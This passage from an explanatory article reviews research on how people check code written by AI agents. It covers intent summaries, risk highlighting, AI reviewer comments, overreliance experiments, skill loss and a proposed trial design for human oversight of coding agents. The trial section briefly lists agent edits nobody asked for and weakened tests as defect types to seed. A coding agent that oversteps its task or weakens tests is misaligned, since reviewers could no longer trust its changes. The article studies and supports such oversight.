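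A graph like this might remind a reviewer that refunds depend on the access check, but it is less useful for finding the faulty line. It can also mislead the reviewer, because a connection the model missed looks the same as no connection.

A graph also doesn't ensure that anyone checks the code. All eight people who had it admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The graph marked newly changed modules 19 times, but the developer looked into an affected module or relationship before making the next request in only nine of those cases. Participants could see the tests supplied with the tasks passing, which may have made checking seem unnecessary.

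### Revealing code gradually

Many AI tools display code as the model generates it, a few characters at a time. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) propose revealing the outer structure first. For a loop, the reader would see an empty loop, then the conditions that control it, and finally the instructions inside. People would read in the order of the program's structure, but they couldn't jump ahead to the part that worries them until the display finishes.

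The researchers tracked the eye movements of 53 people with at least basic Java experience while they read three short programs, each shown for up to 34 seconds. Each person saw one program all at once, one character by character, and one in the structured order. The gaze analysis covers 44 of the 53 people.

When code appeared gradually, people looked at fewer places for longer and jumped back less often, partly because they couldn't look at code that wasn't there yet. They looked at each place even longer with the structured order than with the character-by-character display. But average scores on a comprehension quiz were almost identical (5.00 and 4.93), as were scores on a memory quiz (4.36 and 4.43).

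Several participants said the structured order helped them see how the code was organised. The experiment didn't test whether this order helps people find defects. Each program also fitted on one screen, so the results are weak evidence about reviewing a 300-line diff. About 60% of participants said they usually wait for an AI tool to finish displaying code before they read it. An outline that reviewers can expand themselves would show the structure first without making them wait.

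### Summaries of intent

With a summary, the reviewer starts by reading a few sentences about the change instead of the code. The most useful kind explains why someone wanted the change. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a system at Meta that infers the reason from the developer's conversation with the agent, the agent's plans and related documents. If a change adds a five-second timeout, for example, ARCTIC would explain that the developer wanted to stop the program from hanging when an outside service doesn't respond, while a plain summary might mention only the timeout.

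ARCTIC infers the developer's intent without using the code. Another model then describes the code without access to the conversation, and ARCTIC compares that description with the inferred intent. The result is a "drift" score from 0, where the code does what the developer wanted, to 100, where it does something else entirely or adds something seriously harmful. The reviewer also sees which goals the agent met and which it didn't.

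On 121 AI-written changes, about 12% of the goals ARCTIC listed matched none that a researcher had identified, and it missed about 12% of the researcher's goals. The drift score was less precise, placing 64% of 118 changes in the same category as human raters did, out of five categories. It did well on changes with almost no drift or a great deal of it, but the raters agreed with only a third of its "moderate" labels.

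A comparison like this can't reveal a decision that neither description mentions. If the developer asked to give "support staff" access to invoices and the code grants it to everyone with the support role, the two descriptions match. The drift score would be low even if contractors had that role and nobody wanted them to see invoices. Questions asked before the agent writes the code, like Aporia's, are more likely to expose such a decision.

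Engineers gave a thumbs-up to 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated. This shows they found the summaries plausible, but Maddila and colleagues did not test whether the summaries help reviewers find more defects. Authors who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.8 points more between versions than authors who didn't. This is weak evidence, because authors chose whether to use the new interface and the result only just reached significance in a one-sided test. ARCTIC also measured improvement with the same score it showed to authors, so some may have learned to lower the score without reducing the drift itself.

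Meta also lets authors review some of their own changes with ARCTIC's help and then merge them. The company has not attributed any defects to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Meta considers that revert rate acceptable for an early version.

### Highlighted risks

Highlighting marks a few places that a tool rates as risky so that the reviewer examines them most closely. This helps if the defects are there, but reviewers may neglect the rest of the changes.

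Suppose reviewers find 60% of defects without help. With highlights, they find 90% of the defects in highlighted code but only 10% of the others. If f is the share of defects that the tool highlights, the share that reviewers find is

0.9 × f + 0.1 × (1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.8 × f

| Defects highlighted | Found without highlights | Found with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 74% |
| 62.5% | 60% | 60% |
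| 50% | 60% | 50% |

A tool that highlights half of all defects sounds useful, but here it makes the review worse. The break-even point is 62.5%.

ARCTIC includes a highlighter called Spotlight, which picks out the top few places in a change. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. At least one of Spotlight's top five highlights was in the right place in about 10% of these changes, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer.

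If a tool highlighted 10% of defects, the reviewers in the example would find only 18% of all defects. To do as well as they did without help, they would have to find 57% of the defects outside the highlights, which would mean reading that code almost as carefully as before. Real reviewers would probably learn not to trust such a tool. The test may underrate Spotlight, though, because it counts only problems that human reviewers noticed, so a highlight on a defect they all missed would count as a false alarm.

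A team that tests highlighting should therefore measure how many defects reviewers find in highlighted code and elsewhere, and compare both with reviews done without highlights. The overall rate can hide a serious loss. For example, if a tool highlights 80% of defects but never a fault in an access rule, the overall share of defects found might rise from 60% to 74% while the share of access faults found falls from 60% to 10%. Seeded defects make this easy to measure, as long as the team plants some in code the tool doesn't highlight.

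### Comments from an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer's comments direct attention much as highlights do, but the human reviewer must also judge whether each comment is right. Tufano and colleagues measured the effect of such comments in 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, carried out by 29 developers with professional experience. The researchers had planted problems in the programs, from duplicated code to logic errors.

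In a third of the reviews, participants worked without help. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that review but told participants it was generated automatically, to simulate a much better AI.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
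| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, mean | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence out of 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's review, participants reported more problems but commented on fewer different lines, mostly in places GPT-4 had pointed out. The study recorded where people commented but not where they looked, so they may have read other code and found nothing to comment on.

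The extra problems were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra problems that unaided participants found averaged 1.8, and those from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. GPT-4's help did not increase the number of planted problems found.

The AI reviews didn't save time either. Participants took longer on average with them, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even participants who had the complete review needed time to understand each comment and check it against the code.

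The figures also give a rough estimate of how far attention narrowed. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and participants who started from them typically found 50%. If they kept all of GPT-4's correct findings, they found only about one in seven of the planted problems it had missed, which is close to the 10% in the highlighting example. Unaided participants found about half of all planted problems, but part of that difference may arise because the problems GPT-4 missed were also harder for people to find.

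Comments don't always narrow attention. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which an existing comment about one bug reminded reviewers of a type of bug they don't usually look for, without making them overlook other kinds. A single comment may work as a reminder, while a list of nine comments, about the average for GPT-4's reviews, may look like a finished review.

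The experiment by Tufano and colleagues no longer shows how well AI reviews code, because current models find far more defects than GPT-4 did. They called for replications, but nobody seems to have published one with people and current models. By the highlighting calculation, a better AI reviewer should improve the final result even if people's reliance on it doesn't change. But people might rely on it more as it improves, which would make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

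Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after people have finished their own. This wouldn't save any time, but reviewers would search the whole change before seeing where the AI had found problems.

AI comments also still vary in usefulness. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a 2026 study of open-source code in which developers rejected most of the comments from review agents. In samples of review comments at Meta, 2% of AI comments and 19% of human comments concerned security, while 31% of AI comments and 7% of human comments concerned best practices. Some of the gap may exist because the human sample included only comments that led to a code change, while the AI sample included all kinds.

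### Proposed fixes

The best causal evidence about review interfaces comes from two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024. When a reviewer there asks for a correction, an AI model can write the patch, so the author only has to accept it. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested whether offering these patches slowed down the review.

The patch was meant to save the author time, but in the first trial it appeared below the comment for both the author and the reviewer. Changes stayed in review 5.5% longer than in a control group without AI patches. Reviewers also spent either 5.5% or 6.7% more time looking at each change (the paper gives both figures). Engineers explained that they felt they had to check any AI patch on the page before approving the change.

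In the second trial, Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them. All three measures of time were within 1.3% of the control group's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Authors used the patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

The trials measured time, not defects, so some of the extra checking may have been worthwhile. If an author accepts a faulty patch that the reviewer never opened, the fault becomes part of the change. A tool that collapses proposed fixes should therefore show the reviewer any fix the author has accepted. Reviewers would then check only the accepted patches, which were a small minority at Meta.

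### How reviewers are adapting

Developers are already changing how they review, often with AI. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about using AI for review, 79% use it to understand a pull request and guide their review. Only 25% use it to decide which parts of a pull request to focus on, and 13% to decide which pull requests to review first. In another part of the survey, 57% said they had become more selective about what they pay attention to in a pull request.

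Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than others did, possibly because developers with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI. Respondents may also be wrong that AI made their reviews faster, as developers were about their own speed in METR's trial of coding tools.

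The most common complaints were that AI comments missed some important issues (54% said this happened at least half the time) and that they were too long or complex (53% said the same). To deal with such problems, many developers give the AI instructions specific to their project or run several reviews of the same change. One interviewee has the tool present comments one at a time, because "I cannot tolerate having to scroll back through 15 different things". Another stopped letting an AI reviewer post on its own after colleagues complained, and now sorts through its comments before passing any on.

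Some developers also want to know which code an AI wrote, and Baltes and colleagues recommend telling them. One interviewee checks every condition in code that a person wrote, and another said that with fully AI-written code, reviewers also have to ask whether it is the right change. Others find labels on AI-written code unhelpful or doubt that anyone can say how much of a change is AI-written. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested the effect of labels by tracking reviewers' eyes as they read human-written Python code with planted faults, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers gave the code labelled as AI-generated the same scrutiny but spent more time on it.

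Overreliance, or accepting a wrong AI output without checking it adequately, was the only type of problem for which developers offered no helpful strategy. Forty-six percent said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Some interviewees avoid AI review because they fear losing their understanding of the code. One who now reads fewer changes in detail was still "trying to figure out what's the best way" to understand them.

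Newman and colleagues recommend that tools direct reviewers to risky changes, but warn that this may make people worse at finding defects on their own. They suggest tools could counteract this by showing how uncertain the AI is. That might help where the AI's output reflects its uncertainty, but a defect it missed entirely would still have no warning.

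## Testing whether developers still judge for themselves

Quick approvals, low numbers of reverts and developers' own worries that AI has weakened their reviews don't show how well developers still judge code, though the worries may be justified. "Judgement" can also mean several things, and a tool can improve some of them while harming others.

### Four meanings of intact judgement

In the most obvious sense, developers still judge for themselves if they still find defects in review. A team can plant defects and measure the share that reviewers find. It also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every change will catch every defect.

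Judgement also depends on an accurate mental model of the code, meaning the developer's beliefs about what it does. Researchers can test this model by having developers describe the code's behaviour from memory and counting errors and omissions, as in the Aporia study.

Confidence should also track correctness. After each decision, reviewers can estimate how likely they are to be right. If they average 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, they are overconfident. A test should also check whether reviewers are more confident in their right decisions than in their wrong ones. Someone who reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is accurate on average, but their ratings can't be used to identify which approvals need a second look.

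Finally, developers should keep their skill when they work without the tool. Measuring this requires two tests without the tool, one before they start using it and another weeks later.

Suppose the online shop adopts a tool that warns reviewers about risky access rules. It flags a change that would let contractors open invoices, and the reviewer rejects it. Reviewers now find more defects, and a company that measured only that would call the tool a success. But reviewers who read only the flagged lines may not know that the refund page relies on the same check. If the tool puts a green tick on everything else, reviewers will feel more confident even where it missed a fault. After six months, they may also be worse at finding access faults by themselves.

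### Why people stop checking

Approving a change takes one click, while checking it can take half an hour. In a study of coding agents, one participant rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Others saw no reason to review the code because they could see that the website worked.

AI-written code also tends to look right even when it is wrong. Osmani points out in *Cognitive Surrender* (2026) that such code compiles, passes automatic style checks and resembles the rest of the file.

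Checking is also easier to skip when errors are rare. Suppose one change in 100 has a serious fault, and a reviewer who reads ten changes a day catches half of these faults. The reviewer will catch one about every 20 working days, and 199 of every 200 careful readings will turn up nothing serious. If agents improve until only one change in 1,000 has such a fault, the reviewer will catch one about every 200 working days, or just over nine months. Reviewers will start to think careful reading is pointless long before it stops being useful.

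There is little direct evidence on how code reviewers respond when errors are rare. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less over time. This could mean the reviewers became less vigilant, but they may also have learned correctly that the agents' work was good.

### The cost-benefit account of overreliance

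Overreliance can look like laziness, but it may be a reasonable response to the costs a person faces. On this account, people check an AI's output when the expected benefit to them is greater than the effort:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error to the person > effort of checking

The rule for choosing which changes need review has the same form but counts the whole company's loss. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of a fault, the reviewer catches half of such faults, and cleaning up after one takes the reviewer five hours (300 minutes). Checking the change then saves the reviewer an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 minutes. If checking takes ten minutes, the reviewer is personally better off approving the change unread, even if a fault would cost the company $20,000 and checking would save it an average of $200.

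Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by varying the effort and rewards involved. Earlier research had found that explanations don't reduce overreliance, but in these experiments they did when the task took a lot of effort to do without them. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI more. A bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance. People gave up some money to get an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

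These experiments didn't involve reviewing code, but they suggest that tools must make checking an output less burdensome than accepting it blindly. Accepting takes almost no effort, so its burden is mainly the trouble the person can expect if the output is wrong. In the example, a tool that cut the check from ten minutes to two would make checking worth the reviewer's time.

An explanation helps only if it is easier to check than the code. For the invoice change, a paragraph about user roles might take as long to verify as the two changed lines. A button that opens the shop as a contractor would show within seconds whether the invoice is visible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly recommends making correctness "cheap to challenge".

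Osmani also favours deliberate obstacles, such as a confirmation step before merging. But reviewers can click through an "Are you sure?" box in a second whether or not they have checked, so it gives them no more reason to check. A question they can answer only after checking, such as whether contractors can open the invoice, would help more.

### Experiments on accepting wrong answers

Some of the clearest evidence that people accept wrong AI answers comes from reasoning puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each question had a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that took more thought. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

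Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer without evaluating it. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Summaries of the paper often leave out that the 73.2% covers only questions on which people consulted the AI. Osmani, for example, writes that people accepted the AI's wrong answers 73% of the time.

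In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on only 52.8% of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, and followed its advice 79.8% of the time when they did, so they adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions. Even that figure overstates the harm, because the AI's wrong answer was the mistake people already tend to make. Participants without AI got 54% of the questions wrong.

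The change in accuracy is a better measure of harm. People answered 45.8% of questions correctly without AI, 71.0% when the available AI was right, and 31.5% when it was wrong. If a is the share of questions for which the AI is right, people with access to it should average

31.5% + 39.5% × a

This is higher than 45.8% whenever the AI is right more than about 36% of the time, so following a good AI is often sensible for someone who just wants the right answer. But a reviewer's job is mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done alone.

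Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question. With the AI available, they were 74% accurate when it was right and 38% accurate when it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 82% and did not differ significantly between the two cases. Participants were still more likely to be right when they felt more confident.

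Shaw and Nave then tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. They gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants still followed most of the AI's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the control group. This supports the cost-benefit account, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback. Under a 30-second time limit, participants corrected the AI only about 6% of the time, which is worrying for teams that press reviewers to be quick.

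The length of an AI's answer may also affect whether people judge it for themselves. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI-written answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted an error in the conclusion of seven answers but left the reasoning before it intact, so careful readers could have noticed that the conclusion didn't follow.

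| Length of the wrong answer | Estimated chance of noticing the error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

This might mean that short answers give people too little to check and long ones tire them out. But the intervals overlap, and each length had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot. The answers were also only 42 to 150 words long, so the study doesn't show how long a summary of a code change should be.

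*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as written by AI or by a person made no statistically supported difference. Warning reviewers that an AI wrote the code may therefore help less than making the code simpler.

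### Experiments on understanding and skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether developers learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They conducted the research at Anthropic and recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most had at least seven years of coding experience. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions.

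Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read and find faults in code that used it. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper also describes the gap as 17%, but its reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. Either way, the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

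The largest difference was on questions about debugging, the skill closest to finding defects in an agent's code. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

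| How participants used the AI | People | Mean quiz score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
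| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Two of these groups had the AI write the code and differed mainly in whether they asked questions about it afterwards. The group that asked questions scored 86% and the other scored 39%. This suggests that a tool could protect understanding by getting people to ask questions before they approve a change. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or more capable.

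The participants who had the AI look for faults scored lowest and took longest, so a lot of interaction with an AI isn't necessarily a sign of understanding. The result doesn't show that AI debugging harms learning, because these participants may have been struggling already.

The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned that day and not whether AI eroded skills they already had.

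In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code they have just submitted, which is closer to a reviewer's mental model. They analysed results from 54 computer science students who built a two-player game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed each edit for approval. The others used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

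The agent group built more accurate games in less time but did much worse when answering 12 questions about their own code without seeing the rest of it. The questions covered which elements the code contained, what parts of it were for and what would happen if those parts changed.

Both groups then extended their games using only the chatbot. The agent group had better code to start from but did not do much better. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how accurate the first version was, the agent group did worse. Its better starting code seems to have roughly offset its weaker understanding.

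Students who reviewed the edits more closely understood the code better. The six who sometimes accepted edits automatically by sending the next request averaged 62% on the questions. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. These seven had also scored higher on a web programming test before the study (71% against 60%), so reviewing style may not explain the whole difference. Students also understood their code better when it had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments, which weakly supports keeping changes small.

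Students with the agent recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a tool preserves people's judgement.

Other studies have measured how people perform once AI help is removed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the last phase. The paper links weaker learning to help that replaces people's own reasoning. This complicates the design rule, because making help easier to get can also make it easier to avoid thinking. A tool should make checking easier but leave some of it to the reviewer.

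*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to the teams in two elite competitions, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. The study found no such association among users linked to those teams. One possible explanation is that competitions that forbid AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. It still illustrates why a test without AI is useful, since two people can produce equally good work with AI and have very different skills.

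Most companies would not see such a difference in their own data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is much easier to tell from usage records whether people are applying skills they already have than whether they are forming new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but they cover fewer people than usage records do. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

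### What developers report

Surveys are weaker evidence, because people may not know how carefully they check or may describe how carefully they think they should. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Most respondents (65%) said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

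They also wanted different evidence for AI-written changes. For these, 55% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human-written changes. They relied less on test coverage when reviewing AI-written changes. If still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change for 29%, twice the share for human-written ones.

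The survey is better evidence of what reviewers want from a tool than of how well they judge, even though the answers sound like the opposite of overreliance. Respondents answered the same questions about people and AI side by side, which makes the contrast obvious and may encourage them to exaggerate it. Developers can also act differently than they intend when 30 changes are waiting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell as AI use rose.

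Rahman and colleagues conclude that tools should separate an agent's claims from evidence a person has validated, and make unresolved uncertainty visible. In the online shop, a reviewer would then see whether the agent only wrote that "contractors cannot open invoices" or a colleague tried it. They also propose evaluating coding agents by how much verification the agents leave to reviewers, which is close to the idea behind decision-bound tools.

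For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 developers build an application with their own tools. All but one of the respondents had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Respondents who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs and showed less automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

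A survey can't establish that careful reading prevents bugs, though this is plausible. People who consider themselves careful may remember fewer mistakes, which would exaggerate the link, and people who rarely check may never learn about some of the bugs they accepted, which would hide part of it. The observed sessions avoid some of these problems but involve only 14 people.

Latif and colleagues also found that developers understood code better if they had written it or if it followed their team's shared conventions. Seniority made no such difference. If this holds more widely, a tool could make agents' changes easier to understand by enforcing the team's conventions, and a company shouldn't assume that its senior developers are safe from overreliance.

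### How shallow review can weaken reviewers

Osmani defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. A team could estimate it by choosing parts of its program at random and asking whether anyone can explain each one. If the program doubles in size while the amount people understand stays the same, the share they understand halves.

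The debt can grow by itself. A reviewer who approves an access check without understanding it will have to work out both the old code and the new to judge the next change to that check. The extra work makes the reviewer more likely to approve that change without understanding it too. Osmani reports seeing this pattern mostly in his own work.

Agarwal and colleagues include a similar process in a theory they built from practitioners' articles and forum threads. The theory has 67 relationships between factors such as review depth, comprehension debt and reviewers' skill. In its harmful feedback loop, reviewers learn less about the code from shallow reviews and get less practice at finding faults. Their later reviews are less effective, more faults get through, and the extra repairs leave even less time for careful review.

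The loop could also work in reverse, with thorough reviews keeping reviewers skilled and skilled reviewers needing less time to review thoroughly. If both loops occur in different parts of a company, the company might see no average effect of AI even as its strongest teams improve and its weakest get worse.

This is the weakest kind of evidence here. Agarwal and colleagues treat the documents as practitioners' arguments, not verified facts, and AI may have written some of them. People who write publicly about AI are also more likely to be early adopters, to sell a related product or to be reflecting on something that went wrong. The theory provides hypotheses, and testing this one would require an experiment that follows reviewers for months.

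### How much of the evidence is about review

Most of these studies concern AI assistance in general. Shaw and Nave used reasoning questions, as did Friedman and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin studied people who used a chatbot while learning a programming library. None of them tested a tool that tries to limit what a reviewer must evaluate. Their results show how people can fail, but not how often reviewers fail with a particular tool.

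| Study | Task | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | Accepting wrong answers, confidence |
| Friedman and colleagues | Judging AI-written reasoning | Finding errors |
| Shen and Tamkin | Learning a programming library | Knowledge right after the task |
| Balepur and colleagues | Building and extending a small game | Mental model, a follow-up task without the agent |
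| Singh and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting code revisions | Accepting wrong code |
| Aporia study | Designing and building a feature | Mental model, stability of confidence |
| Tufano and colleagues | Reviewing code with AI comments | Finding planted problems, average confidence |

The last four are closer to a reviewer's work. But participants in the Aporia study and the study by Balepur and colleagues worked on their own software, while a reviewer usually reads a change that someone else requested. None of the seven measured all four kinds of judgement, and none tested people again weeks later without the tool.

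### A test that a tool maker could run

A tool maker could test all four kinds of judgement in one trial. Developers who regularly review code would first judge a few changes without any AI, to measure their skill. The tool maker would then randomly assign half to the new tool and half to an ordinary diff view that shows the same test results. Both groups would review changes by the same agent, because otherwise the trial might measure the quality of the code instead of the tool.

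After several weeks of normal use, each participant would review 12 changes. Eight would contain one seeded defect each and four would have none. The defects should vary, such as an access rule that admits the wrong people, a missing requirement, an edit nobody asked for and a weakened test. Some should be in places where the tool doesn't direct attention, because otherwise the trial can't show whether people notice what the tool leaves out. For a decision-bound tool, at least one defect should be a choice missing from its list.

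Ordinary changes contain too few defects to test whether developers still judge for themselves. Jarmak gives an example of the same problem in testing automated graders, where a sample of 100 ordinary items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The number of seeded defects also determines how small an effect the trial can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

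n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

chances to find a defect, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the two groups find. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, n is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 384. With eight defects per person, that means 48 people in each group. The real number is higher, because some people find most defects and some defects are easy for everyone. Most of the experiments described here were much smaller.

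After each decision and before any feedback, participants would estimate the chance that they had decided correctly. At the end of the session, they would describe from memory what one of the changes does, including who can now do what. Two people who don't know which tool each participant used would compare the descriptions with the program's actual behaviour. The tool maker shouldn't announce the memory test in advance, since people who expect questions will probably read more carefully. Balepur and colleagues also kept their questions secret until participants had submitted their code.

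The questions should be about what the code does. Balepur and colleagues partly tested whether people remembered which functions their code contained, which would unfairly penalise a tool designed so that people don't have to read the implementation. For example, a reviewer should know that contractors can't open invoices, but doesn't need to remember the name of the function that checks access.

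About a month later, both groups would stop using their tools and review new changes with seeded defects, using only an ordinary diff. The tool maker would compare each group's results with its first session. Both groups might improve through practice, so the tool maker would check whether the tool group improved less, or declined more, than the other group. The organisers should also record participants' screens, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, roughly a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

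The tool maker has to decide before the trial what would count as failure:

| Kind of judgement | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Finding defects | Reviewers find a smaller share overall, miss more of any serious type, or raise many more false alarms |
| Mental model | Descriptions contain more wrong beliefs or leave out more important behaviour |
| Confidence | Confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy, or differs less between right and wrong decisions |
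| Lasting skill | Without the tool, reviewers do worse than the comparison group after allowing for their first results |

For each measure, the tool maker should set the largest acceptable loss, such as five percentage points, and pass the tool only if the data rule out anything worse. A trial with ten people would probably show no significant difference even if the tool did serious harm, so the lack of one isn't enough to pass the tool. Ruling out a loss of five points takes far more people than detecting a loss of ten, so a small company may have to accept a less certain answer or run the trial together with its customers.

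The trial should also record how long each review takes. If reviewers find more defects only because they spend twice as long, the tool may be worth using for access rules but doesn't reduce the work of reviewing. If they save time but fail on any of the four measures, they may have saved it by checking less.

Teams can reasonably weigh the measures differently. A hobbyist may not care about keeping any skill. A bank that expects its reviewers to catch the tool's mistakes or keep working during an outage should care about lasting skill, even if reviewers normally have the tool.

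A session with eight defects in 12 changes can't show whether people stay alert when faults are rare, and participants will probably try harder than usual because they know it is a test. To measure ordinary vigilance, a company could plant a few defects among real changes over several months, with its reviewers' general consent. The software would have to block those changes from merging even if someone approved them. The company could also tell reviewers immediately whether they had caught the defect, which would give them some of the feedback that everyday reviewing lacks. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback combined with small payments doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, but none of these studies tried this with code reviewers.
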